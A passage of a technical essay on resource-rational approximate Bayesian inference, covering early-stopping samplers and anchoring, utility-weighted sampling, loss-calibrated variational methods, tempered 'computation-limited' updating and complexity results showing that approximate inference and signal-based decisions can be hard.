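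On average, predictions moved 41% of the way from an inferred starting point of about 7.5 minutes late to the actual departure time. Deducting points for time reduced this adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, while deducting points for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. It was largest, at 57.8%, with a penalty only for errors, and smallest, at 19.6%, with a penalty only for time. Both effects are in the direction the model predicts.

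The overall 41% figure is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks. The actual departure time on each trial was a random draw, so even the best possible forecaster would predict too early a time for buses that ran very late and too late a time for those that didn't. This analysis would count those errors as insufficient adjustment. In a second experiment, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a suggested time. The low and high suggestions were 20 minutes apart in the example timetable, but the average predictions were only 2 minutes apart.

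The differences between conditions are more convincing, because the buses were equally unpredictable in all of them. They show that people put more effort into predictions when errors cost more, and less when time costs more. Many procedures that improve with effort would produce the same pattern, and Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment with two levels of each cost can't distinguish gradual adjustment from a switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking. Researchers have also disputed, for longer, whether people adjust from anchors at all. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no evidence of adjustment in the standard task. A rival explanation is that considering an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it.

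According to *The samplr package*, Bruckner and colleagues later took up the idea of early stopping, using a Markov chain model to explain anchoring and perseveration, the tendency to repeat one's last answer despite new information. Children and older adults show both biases more strongly.

For an artificial agent, the main problem with early stopping is that averaging many runs doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the posterior probability of a disease is 10%, and every chain starts from the hypothesis that the patient has it and stops when half of the starting point's influence remains. The chance that a chain ends on the disease is then $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1$, or 55%. About 55% of a thousand such chains would end on the disease, and the large sample would make that estimate look precise. The corrections for small samples in the previous section don't fix this, since they assume draws from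 the true posterior. Running each chain six times as long would bring the figure down to 11.4%. If both figures lead to the same treatment, the extra steps are worthwhile only if someone will use the probability itself.

### Sampling outcomes by their stakes

Stopping early saves time but introduces bias. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu introduce bias deliberately, to deal with rare disasters. An agent that samples outcomes according to their probability needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of declining Russian roulette.

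Their solution uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method. The agent draws $s$ outcomes from some other distribution $q$, called the proposal, and corrects for this by giving each outcome the weight $w=p/q$, where $p$ is its true probability. The estimate of expected utility is the weighted average

$$\hat U=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

For a large number of samples, the variance of this estimate is approximately

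$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_o\frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\big(u(o)-\bar u\big)^2,$$

where $\bar u$ is the true expected utility. The best proposal makes this as small as possible. Since the probabilities in $q$ sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_o\frac{p(o)^2\big(u(o)-\bar u\big)^2}{q(o)}\;\ge\;\Big(\sum_o p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar u|\Big)^2.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so no proposal can do better than that. The two sides are equal exactly when

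$$q(o)\propto p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar u|.$$

The agent should therefore draw each outcome in proportion to its probability times how far its utility is from the mean utility. Lieder and colleagues call this utility-weighted sampling.

This result has two difficulties. First, the formula contains $\bar u$, the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average result of similar past decisions, or with zero if the agent has no reason to expect a gain or a loss. Second, the derivation ignores the bias of the weighted average. That is reasonable with many samples, because the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, but the method is meant for agents that can draw only a few.

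Using zero also lets the agent decide by counting gains and losses and going with the majority. The agent draws each outcome in proportion to the size of its contribution to expected utility, whether positive or negative, so a draw is more likely to be a loss than a gain exactly when the expected utility is negative. With this shortcut, one sample is enough in Russian roulette, because more than 99.99% of draws are deaths. Under the exact formula, only half of the draws would be deaths, and the agent would need 14 samples for the same reliability.

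The method also works for rare gains. Suppose an agent can choose between \$1 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning \$99 and a 90% chance of losing \$1. The gamble is much better on average. With two utility-weighted samples, the agent chooses the gamble about 84% of the time. With two ordinary samples, it would choose it only 19% of the time, because it would usually imagine two losses.

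Lieder and colleagues suggest that human memory does something similar by storing extreme experiences more strongly. They asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and analyzed 78 participants' answers. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. But murder is also far rarer than headaches, and anything that pulls estimates away from zero, including the Bayesian sampler's correction, would exaggerate the frequency of rare events. Lieder and colleagues point to a separate study in which the effect didn't depend on frequency.

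A designer can't rely on memory in the same way, because an agent can't recall a disaster that has never happened. To sample disasters more often, the agent must first find them, and the analysis doesn't include the computation that search takes.

### A disaster with a 1% chance

A gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of gaining 1 has an expected utility of $-1+0.99=-0.01$. The loss is 99.99 from this mean and the gain is 1.01. The proposal weights each outcome by its probability times its distance from the mean, so the loss gets a weight of $0.01\times99.99=0.9999$ and the gain gets $0.99\times1.01=0.9999$. The agent therefore simulates the loss half of the time. The same is true of any gamble with two outcomes, because these two products are always equal when distances are measured from the mean.

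If the agent reported how often it imagined the disaster, it would say 50% on average. The weights are meant to correct this, with each simulated loss weighted by $0.01/0.5=0.02$ and each simulated gain by $0.99/0.5=1.98$. With two samples, there is a 25% chance that both are gains, and the weighted estimate of the disaster's probability is then zero. There is a 50% chance of one of each, which gives exactly 1%. There is a 25% chance that both are losses, and the estimate is then 100%, because the weighted average divides by the total weight and all of that weight is on losses. The average estimate is 25.5%.

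| Samples | Average weighted estimate | Typical error, weighted | Typical error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5% | 49.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 1.4% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. With two samples, the weighted estimate is far worse than an ordinary frequency. With ten, the two are about equally accurate. With 20, the weighted estimate is much better, and ordinary sampling would need about 300 draws to match it. Overrepresenting an event can therefore help an agent report that event's probability more accurately, provided that the agent weights its samples and draws enough of them.

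### Fitting an approximate posterior to a loss

Machine-learning researchers have applied the same idea to variational methods. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argue that the measure of closeness to the posterior should depend on the decision. They measure an approximation by the extra loss an agent should expect, under the exact posterior, from acting on it. An approximation that leads to the best action has an extra loss of zero, however wrong its probabilities are. "Loss-calibrated" therefore means fitted to a loss, not that the probabilities match frequencies.

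The extra loss is hard to minimize directly, since calculating it requires the exact posterior. Their practical method uses a lower bound. If all utilities are positive, then for any action $a$ and approximate posterior $q$,

$$\ln\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid y)\,U(\theta,a)\;\ge\;\sum_\theta q(\theta)\ln U(\theta,a)-D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the action's expected utility. On the right, the KL divergence keeps $q$ close to the posterior, while the other term pulls $q$ towards states where the action has high utility. The algorithm alternates between improving $q$ and improving the action. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) later adapted this approach to neural networks in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

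If $q$ can take any form, the right-hand side is largest when $q$ is proportional to the posterior probability times the utility, which closely resembles the proposal distribution in utility-weighted sampling. Suppose the posterior probability of a fault in a machine is 5%. Shutting the machine down has utility 50 if there is a fault and 1 if there isn't, while leaving it on has utility 1 if there is a fault and 3 if there isn't. Shutting down is better, with an expected utility of 3.45 against 2.90. But the $q$ fitted to shutting down gives a fault a probability of 72%, and the $q$ fitted to leaving the machine on gives it 1.7%, so neither should be reported as the probability of a fault.

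The conflict disappears if the agent's utility is a proper score of its stated probabilities, because fitting the approximation to the decision then means making those probabilities accurate. But most agents also have to act, so their utility depends on more than that score.

### Using one approximation for both

One reply is that the agent can keep the weights and use them to answer other questions. This works reasonably well in the 1% example. For a question unrelated to the gamble, such as whether it will rain, half the samples carry almost no weight, so the agent needs about twice as many samples as an ordinary sampler would, provided it draws a fair number.

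The loss of accuracy can be much larger. Lieder and colleagues give the example of riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Suppose the ride has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, which has a utility of −1 billion, and otherwise has a utility of 1. If the agent uses the shortcut that replaces the mean with zero, about 999 in 1,000 draws are fatal accidents. This works very well for deciding to wear a helmet. But if the agent draws 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that all of them are accidents, and its weighted estimate of the risk is then 100%. For unrelated questions, the agent needs about 1,000 times as many samples as an ordinary sampler. The exact formula is far safer here because only half of its draws are accidents.

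The agent can instead divide the summed weight of the disaster samples by the number of samples, rather than by the total weight. This makes the estimate right on average. In the 1% example with two samples, the agent then reports a disaster probability of 0%, 1% or 2%. But this method requires the actual probabilities in $p$, and a limited agent often knows them only relative to one another. The reports can also be incoherent. If both samples are gains, the agent gives 0% to the disaster and 198% to its absence. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reports coherent but introduces the bias shown in the table.

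The agent could also run a second estimate just for reporting. For a common event, ordinary sampling may be good enough. For a rare one, the formula for the best proposal still applies, with a utility of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and it again puts half of the draws on the event. Each event therefore has its own best sampler, but running a separate one for every question takes more compute and may produce contradictory answers. A designer who knows which questions people will ask can include the accuracy of the answers in the utility from the start. Otherwise, a less specialized approximation may be the better choice, even though it is somewhat worse for the decision.

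## Updating less than the evidence warrants because updating is costly

Unlike the analyses of sampling, which determine how long to run a particular algorithm, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) doesn't assume an algorithm. It adds a penalty for changing one's beliefs and derives the belief that an agent should end up with. The result is a version of Bayes' rule that gives new evidence less than its full weight. An agent that follows this rule is systematically underconfident, so someone who knows the penalty can sometimes recover the exact posterior from the agent's stated probability.

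### The updating rule

Let $q_0$ be the agent's prior, $L(h)$ the likelihood of the data under hypothesis $h$, and $p$ the exact posterior. The agent chooses a new belief $q$ that minimizes

$$D(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,q_0).$$

The first term penalizes distance from the exact posterior. The second charges the agent for moving away from its prior, at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. Writing out both divergences and collecting terms gives

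$$(1+\lambda)\sum_h q(h)\ln\frac{q(h)}{p(h)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,q_0(h)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $1+\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $q$ and the denominator, once we rescale the denominator to sum to 1. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best $q$ is proportional to the denominator. The exact posterior is itself proportional to $q_0L$. Substituting this in, the two powers of the prior add up to 1, and

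$$q(h)\propto q_0(h)\,L(h)^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The prior keeps its full weight, and only the likelihood's weight shrinks, which statisticians call tempering the likelihood. If $\lambda$ is zero, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and as $\lambda$ grows, the agent stays closer to its prior. Gershman points out in *The Bayesian brain* that with two hypotheses, the rule multiplies the log-likelihood ratio by $1/(1+\lambda)$. He suggests that a brain could do this by damping the firing of the neurons that carry the evidence.

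Suppose bag A contains 70% red chips and bag B contains 30%. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws two chips from it with replacement, and both are red. Each red chip multiplies the odds on bag A by 7/3, so the exact odds are 49 to 9 and the posterior is 84.5%. If $\lambda$ is 1, the exponent is one half, so the odds are 7 to 3 and the agent reports a probability of 70%, which is the exact posterior after one red chip.

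Over many repetitions, the bag is A in 84.5% of the cases where the agent assigns A a probability of 70%. The agent's expected Brier score over all possible pairs of chips is 0.193, compared with 0.181 for the exact posterior. With an even prior, the agent still bets as well as an exact reasoner, because tempering never changes which bag looks more likely. With an uneven prior, it can. If bag A is chosen only 20% of the time, two red chips raise its exact probability to 57.6%, but the agent assigns it 36.8% and bets on the less likely bag.

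### Evidence from urn experiments

Psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, and people usually move their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. To measure the shortfall, researchers fit the equation

$$\ln(\text{reported odds})=a\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})+b\ln(\text{prior odds}).$$

Exact Bayesian updating requires $a$ and $b$ to be 1. Computation-limited updating also requires $b$ to be 1, but it requires $a$ to be $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is at most 1.

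Zhu and colleagues averaged the estimates from eight papers, using data that the economist Daniel Benjamin compiled for a review. The average exponent on the likelihood was 0.47 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.48), which implies a $\lambda$ of about 1.1. The average exponent on the prior was 0.90 (0.88 to 0.91). They also ran their own regressions on 127 observations from four papers in which people updated repeatedly as chips appeared. In these regressions, the exponents were 0.33 on the likelihood and 0.95 on the prior (0.90 to 1.00).

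The evidence clearly gets less weight than the prior, as the theory predicts. The prior's exponent of 0.90 is close to the predicted value of 1, but the interval excludes 1. Gershman thinks the difference is small enough to ignore. That seems fair for a single update, but the difference compounds over many. If someone raised their previous odds to the power 0.90 at every update, the first chip would have 39% of its original weight after nine more updates. With the meta-analysis exponents, the confidence of a person who drew only red chips would level off at about 98% instead of approaching certainty.

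The analysis needs a further assumption to get a prior exponent below 1. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, shows that this follows if the agent also dislikes beliefs that are close to certain. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues studied a cost of this kind in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, where people infer the bias of a coin from its flips. A cost on precise beliefs makes the agent forget old observations and overestimate small probabilities, whereas a cost on unpredictability makes it underestimate them. So the assumption that updating is costly doesn't by itself imply any particular bias.

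We also can't tell from the exponents whether people underweight evidence when they update or when they report. The analysis of the 127 observations treats each report as the prior for the next one. Suppose that people track the exact odds, starting from an even prior, but raise them to the power 0.33 before reporting because they don't like to sound too sure. Each new chip then shifts the reported log odds by 0.33 of the proper amount, while the previous report carries over in full. The regression would give exponents of 0.33 and 1, just as it would for someone who tempers every update with a $\lambda$ of 2. Zhu and colleagues mention such response biases as one of several older explanations, along with misjudging how informative the chips are.

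Two other findings fit the theory more loosely. People give evidence less weight when it is stronger, either because the bags differ more or because they see more chips. A fixed $\lambda$ would produce the same exponent in every case, so Zhu and colleagues fix the computational cost and let $\lambda$ vary to reproduce the pattern. Children's answers also match Bayes' rule more often as they get older, which Zhu and colleagues simulate by lowering the computational cost evenly from preschoolers to adults. But they chose those costs rather than measuring them, so the simulation shows little more than that the model can accommodate the trend.

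### Information as a stand-in for computation

The idea of charging for KL divergence comes from earlier work. Ortega and Braun (2013) modeled bounded rationality on thermodynamics, where changing the state of a physical system takes energy. In this approach, an agent with utility function $U$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}D(q\,\|\,q_0),$$

and the solution is $q\propto q_0e^{\beta U}$. This has the same form as the distribution of a physical system's states at temperature $1/\beta$. Zhu and colleagues compare $\lambda$ to the rate of exchange between information and energy in such theories. If we use the log-likelihood as the utility and set $\beta$ to $1/(1+\lambda)$, we get their updating rule.

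When an agent is choosing an action, a larger $\beta$ always brings it closer to the best one, but when it is updating a belief, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the exact posterior and anything larger makes it overreact. An infinite $\beta$ would put all the probability on whichever hypothesis fits the data best, regardless of the prior.

Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, also limits the flow of information. As *The Bayesian brain* notes, if an agent updates exactly, the average KL divergence between its posterior and its prior equals the mutual information between the hidden state and the signal, which measures how much the signal reveals about the state on average. Models of rational inattention typically limit this same quantity. In these models, the agent takes in a limited signal and updates on it correctly, so its probabilities stay calibrated if its model is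 right, whereas an agent with tempered updating takes in the whole signal but updates on it too little.

The urn example shows the difference and a weakness in the cost measure. An inattentive agent might notice only the first chip and update on it exactly. It would always say 70% or 30%, and it would be calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.210 and an average KL cost of 0.082, using natural logarithms. The tempered agent with a $\lambda$ of 1 has a better Brier score of 0.193. Its average KL cost is only 0.048, even though it processes both chips, because it often sees one of each color and stays at 50%.

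KL cost also doesn't add up across updates the way computing time does. Moving from 50% to 84.5% in one step has a KL cost of 0.262. Stopping at 70% on the way reduces the total to 0.139, with 0.082 for the first step and 0.057 for the second. If the agent could split the evidence into smaller and smaller pieces, the total would approach zero, though a computer would probably take longer to make all those updates. An agent could also read a thousand documents, find that they support both sides equally, and end up where it started with a KL cost of zero.

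*Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) partly defends using KL divergence as the cost of updating. It builds decisions from small steps that each reduce uncertainty, and considers the class of cost functions that increase with every such step. If an agent trades utility against KL divergence, raising $\beta$ increases its cost under every function in the class. KL divergence may therefore rank levels of effort correctly even if it gets the amounts wrong. But a designer deciding whether another second of computation is worthwhile needs the amounts, and the result doesn't relate these costs, which are defined on probabilities, to processor time.

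### One price for every algorithm

An obvious objection to the derivation is that the agent is supposed to stay close to $p$, the exact posterior, which it can't compute. Algebraically, this is easy to get around. The log of the posterior is the log prior plus the log-likelihood minus a constant, so the same $q$ also minimizes

$$D(q\,\|\,q_0)-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\sum_h q(h)\ln L(h).$$

Strzalecki derives the tempered rule from an objective of this form, which mentions only the prior and the likelihood.

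But this doesn't make the answer any easier to compute. Strzalecki points out that when the evidence has full weight, solving the minimization is as hard as applying Bayes' rule, because the answer is the same. Lowering the exponent doesn't help, because the agent still has to evaluate the likelihood of every hypothesis and sum the results to make the probabilities add up to 1. For sorting ten objects into groups, that sum has more than 100,000 terms, whatever $\lambda$ is. In the urn example, the agent does the full exact calculation and then takes a square root. Practical variational methods take less computation because they restrict $q$ to a simple family, which this derivation doesn't do.

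The designer also needs a value for $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the best value, but the expression they minimize keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows, so minimizing it as written would mean the agent never updates. Adding a term for a fixed limit on belief change would correct this, but the designer would then have to specify the limit.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a single $\lambda$ can nevertheless represent many algorithms. Markov chain Monte Carlo becomes more accurate with more samples, and variational methods with more optimizer steps. An algorithm that approaches the posterior faster is more accurate for the same work, which they represent by a lower $\lambda$. As evidence, they compare how fast the two kinds of algorithm converge. Optimizers usually converge faster on convex problems, where following the slope downhill always leads to the best solution. For a class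 of problems with an irregular region of radius $R$, they cite a proof by Ma and colleagues that sampling needs a number of steps proportional to $R/\Delta$ to get within an error of $\Delta$, while any optimizer needs a number proportional to $(1/\Delta)^R$. If $R$ is 6 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, and we ignore the constants, sampling needs 60 steps and an optimizer needs a million.

This is a good reason to think efficiency varies between algorithms. It also shows that $\lambda$ can't be a fixed property of an algorithm, since the ranking of samplers and optimizers depends on the problem. But we can't infer from it what an unfinished answer looks like. For the updating rule to describe an algorithm that stops early, the algorithm's intermediate answers would have to equal the prior times some power of the likelihood. A few methods do work this way, such as samplers that start from the prior and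 gradually raise the exponent on the likelihood from 0 to 1. Stopping one of these halfway would leave a tempered posterior. An ordinary Markov chain that stops early is instead biased towards its starting point, which may be far from the prior.

Small samples don't fit the rule either. In the disease test from the beginning, a positive result raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%. A tempered agent with a $\lambda$ of 1 would say 0.3%, between the two. With five samples and a uniform prior on probabilities, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues would report 15% on average, far above both. Both accounts predict "conservative" judgments, but here their errors fall on opposite sides of the posterior.

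Zhu and colleagues expect approximation methods to behave like their rule as long as beliefs move further with more computation. That condition is too weak, because methods that meet it can start from different beliefs and move along different paths. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of distance, and that people's priors and likelihoods may not be the ones they assume. In a later article in *Psychological Review*, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), Zhu and Griffiths report that the theory's predictions are consistent with several underlying models, particularly ones based on approximate Bayesian inference. This may be enough for a psychologist who wants to know why people underreact, but a designer still has to choose the algorithm by other means.

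### Recovering the exact posterior

The rule is more useful for interpreting a stated probability. If an agent really does temper its likelihood and we know both $\lambda$ and its prior, then

$$\text{exact odds}=\frac{(\text{stated odds})^{1+\lambda}}{(\text{prior odds})^{\lambda}}.$$

With an even prior, the denominator is 1, so the correction is just to raise the stated odds to the power $1+\lambda$. In the urn example, squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, which recovers the 84.5%. Ignoring an uneven prior can move the estimate further from the exact answer. When bag A had a prior probability of 20%, the agent stated 36.8% and the exact answer was 57.6%. Squaring the stated odds without dividing by the prior odds lowers the estimate to 25.4%, when it should have risen.

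The recovered probability is also sensitive to $\lambda$. If we thought $\lambda$ was 2 when it was really 1, we would turn the 70% into 92.7%. Random errors grow too, since the correction multiplies any error in the stated log odds by $1+\lambda$. If the agent's 70% could easily have come out as 65% or 75%, the recovered value with $\lambda = 1$ could be from about 78% to 90%.

A harder problem is that other kinds of cautious updating need a different correction. The derivation measures accuracy by $D(q\,\|\,p)$, whereas the expected loss in log score is $D(p\,\|\,q)$. If we reverse both divergences in the objective, the best belief becomes a plain weighted average,

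$$q=\frac{p+\lambda q_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

*Conservative Updating* (2021) instead derives the same form from assumptions about how an agent's preferences should change when it learns something. A third possible rule sets a hard limit on how far the agent may move its beliefs in one update. The table compares these rules when bag A and bag B start out equally likely and several red chips appear at once, with a $\lambda$ of 1 for the first two rules and a maximum KL divergence of 0.1 for the third.

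| Red chips | Exact posterior | Tempered likelihood | Average of prior and posterior | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 84.5% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 98.6% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The three reports are almost the same after two chips but very different after ten. Squaring the odds after ten chips recovers the exact posterior only for the tempered likelihood. For the averaging agent, it would turn 75% into 90%, which is still much too low. The agent with limited movement reports 72% whether it has seen two red chips or ten, so no correction can work. But it would reach the exact posterior if the chips arrived one at a time, because each step would then be within the limit.

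Even when we know the exponent, we also need to know what causes it. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) treats the cost of changing a belief and the weight on the likelihood as separate parameters. If the agent doesn't prefer any belief over another, its exponent depends only on the ratio of the two, so an agent reluctant to change its beliefs and one that cares little about fitting the data can behave identically. The model also allows for agents that want some hypotheses to be true. Raising such an agent's odds to a power would amplify its wishful thinking as well as its evidence.

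For software, the correction is often unnecessary, because a program that explicitly computes a tempered likelihood already has the full likelihood and could report the exact posterior with no extra computation. The correction is more relevant to a person or a system whose workings are hidden, and $\lambda$ must then be estimated from a record of past statements and outcomes. One can fit the exponent that makes those statements best calibrated, without assuming anything about how much computation updating takes.

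Sometimes it is better not to undo the tempering. Strzalecki notes that some statisticians and machine-learning researchers recommend it as protection against a wrong model, and it is also applied to the posteriors of neural networks. For the patient whose second test always repeats the result of the first, an exponent of one half reduces the combined factor from 100 to 10, which corrects the probability from 9% to 1%. Someone who assumed the tempering was due to a shortage of computation and undid it would return to the mistaken 9%.

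## Hardness results and the charge that the guidance is arbitrary

Critics of resource-rational analysis raise two kinds of objection. Computer scientists have proved that, on standard assumptions, no fast method gives even roughly correct answers to every Bayesian inference problem. Psychologists and philosophers add that the analyst chooses how heavily to penalize computation and which methods to compare, so the recommendation may reflect those choices more than the problem.

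### Why approximation can be as hard as exact inference

Many of the proofs concern Bayesian networks, which describe a large probability distribution compactly by listing, for each variable, the few others it directly depends on. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, credits Cooper (1990) with showing that exact inference in these networks can be NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby (1993) with showing that accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

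An example shows why even a rough estimate can be infeasible to compute. A logical formula with 60 true-or-false variables has about $10^{18}$ possible settings, and deciding whether any setting makes a formula true is a standard NP-hard problem. Suppose a device sets the variables by tossing 60 fair coins, then tosses one more. If the last coin lands heads, a light comes on exactly when the formula is true. If it lands tails, the light comes on with probability $2^{-120}$, regardless of the formula.

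An agent sees that the light is on and wants the probability that the last coin landed heads. If no setting makes the formula true, the answer is zero. If exactly one setting does, the answer is

$$\frac{2^{-60}}{2^{-60}+2^{-120}},$$

which is almost exactly 100%. More solutions push it even closer. An estimate within 40 percentage points of the correct posterior would therefore settle whether the formula has a solution.

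The difficulty comes from conditioning on the evidence. About 2,400 simulations of the device are enough to estimate, to within 2 percentage points, how often the light comes on. But to estimate the probability of heads given the light, a simple sampler can use only the simulations in which the light comes on. If the formula has one solution, getting one such simulation takes about $2^{61}$ attempts on average, or 73 years at a billion per second. More sophisticated methods are much faster on many formulas, but if P ≠ NP, none is fast on every formula.

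Cognitive scientists have often answered the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the mind only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this answer isn't enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, which is a step in many models of vision, language and social reasoning. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold is NP-hard, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

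Yet modelers often find that approximate algorithms work quickly and well. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scope between the model, which covers every possible input, and the algorithm, which performs well only on some. They recommend finding out which restrictions on the inputs make the problem easy. One known restriction is bounded tree-width, which roughly means that the network's connections stay close to a branching tree. For example, a program can process a chain of 60 two-valued variables one link at a time, with a few multiplications per link, instead of listing about $10^{18}$ combinations.

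This restriction makes exact inference fast too, so the restriction is what makes the problem tractable. It is harder to say whether there are problems where only approximation is fast. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable when both the tree-width and the number of values per variable are bounded, but that researchers know much less about which constraints make approximate inference tractable.

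### Acting well after a hard signal

These results are about computing probabilities or explanations. Liu shows that the problem is still hard in general for an agent that only needs to know which action is better, even when the decision itself is tiny.

Liu's model fixes the possible states, the actions, the prior and the utilities. The agent receives a signal and a full description of the program that produced it, including how that program uses random bits, but not a table of how likely each signal is in each state. Liu compares the agent to an investor who understands how a firm's accounts, managers and auditors produce a disclosure, but still has to work out what the disclosure implies.

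Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and the agent can repair it or leave it alone. The right choice earns 10 and the wrong one earns 4. A monitoring device either sounds an alarm or stays silent. Liu's first theorem implies that no fast method always makes the Bayes-optimal choice for every possible device. More generally, such a method exists only if some action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The theorem assumes P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems with fast solutions, and PP includes deciding whether more than half of a formula's settings make it true.

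The proof needs only two signals. The device picks a random setting of the formula's variables. If the formula comes out true, the alarm sounds with a probability of 60% when the machine is faulty and 40% when it is sound. If the formula comes out false, these two probabilities swap. When a fraction $z$ of all settings make the formula true, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=0.4+0.2z.$$

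Repairing is the better choice exactly when this exceeds 50%, and so exactly when $z$ exceeds one half. An agent that always chose correctly would therefore solve the majority problem. (Liu's full construction also rules out ties.)

A designer needn't worry much about this first result. If the formula has 60 variables and one more than half of its settings make it true, the posterior is above 50% by about $2\times10^{-19}$, and the wrong choice loses almost nothing. Liu's second theorem is more troubling because it allows for errors. It asks for a method that, after every signal that can occur, earns at least a fraction $c$ of the best possible expected utility. Ignoring the signal and always taking the same action can guarantee

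$$\gamma=\max_a\min_\theta\frac{u(a,\theta)}{\max_{a'}u(a',\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the state. In the example, this is 4/10, or 40%. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee any more than this, even 40.001%. Tossing a coin between the two actions does guarantee 70% on average whatever the state, but going beyond that is again hard under a similar assumption.

This proof also uses two signals. We make two shorter formulas from one by setting its first variable to true and then to false. We then build an alarm that draws a random setting of the remaining variables. If the machine is faulty, the alarm goes off when that setting makes the first short formula true, and if the machine is working, it goes off when the setting makes the second one true. Suppose we tell the agent that the alarm has gone off, and it chooses to repair the machine. Then the second formula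 can't be the only one with a solution, because otherwise the alarm would prove that the machine was working, and repairing it would earn only 40% of the best utility. So if either formula has a solution, the first does, and we can discard the second. If the agent leaves the machine alone, we discard the first formula for the same reason. With 60 variables, repeating this for each one leaves a single setting to check, so we ask the agent 60 questions instead of searching through $10^{18}$ settings.

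The alarm in this construction may almost never sound, although interpreting it correctly when it does can be worth a great deal. It is more reasonable to require the agent to do well on average over the signals it receives. In the example, the agent earns 7 on average without using the signal and could earn 10 if it knew the state, so ignoring the signal guarantees 70% of the best average utility. Liu shows that a fast method still can't guarantee more than this for every device, even if it may use random numbers and occasionally fail.

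This third result assumes BPP ≠ SZK, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. BPP contains the problems that a fast randomized method can solve with a small chance of error. One of the hardest problems in SZK is to tell whether two programs with random outputs have nearly identical output distributions or almost entirely different ones. Liu builds the signal from the outputs of two such programs, and the state determines which program supplies each part. An agent that reliably used the signal to do better than guessing would show that the two distributions differ. Several cryptographic systems depend on problems of this kind being hard.

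Here, though, the proof needs an enormous number of possible signals. If there are few, simulation works. For each state, the agent runs the device's program $N$ times and counts how often it produces the signal that was actually observed. It uses these frequencies in place of the unknown likelihoods, weights them by the prior, and takes the action with the highest estimated utility. To earn at least a fraction $c$ of the best average utility, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the number of runs per state has to grow in proportion to

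$$\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-c)^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible signals. With Liu's explicit bound, guaranteeing 90% of the best utility with 95% confidence in the machine example takes about 1,000 runs per state for two signals and 15,000 for a hundred. For $2^{60}$ signals, the bound is about $10^{20}$. Liu shows that, in a simple matching task, methods of this kind can't do better than this formula by more than a constant factor. Whether a deterministic method could also achieve a good average with few signals remains open, although Liu expects that one could.

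The conclusions about the agent's stated probabilities differ from those about its choices. Always saying 50% would be calibrated in all these examples, so the agent needs computation for sharpness, not calibration. A method that does well on average can also mislead someone about a rare signal. If the alarm never sounds in 1,000 simulations, the agent has no simulated cases from which to estimate the probability of a fault after an alarm, and it may keep saying 50% when the alarm proves that the machine is faulty.

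### How far a designer can avoid the hard cases

All these theorems concern the worst case. Liu points out that signals from particular processes may still be easy to interpret, because their likelihoods are quick to calculate or because a few summary numbers carry all the relevant information. The theorems also describe how running time grows, not whether a method is practical for a given problem. A method with exponential running time may be fine for ten variables, and one classed as fast may be too slow to use. An analysis of typical cases would be more useful to a designer, but Liu leaves this for future work.

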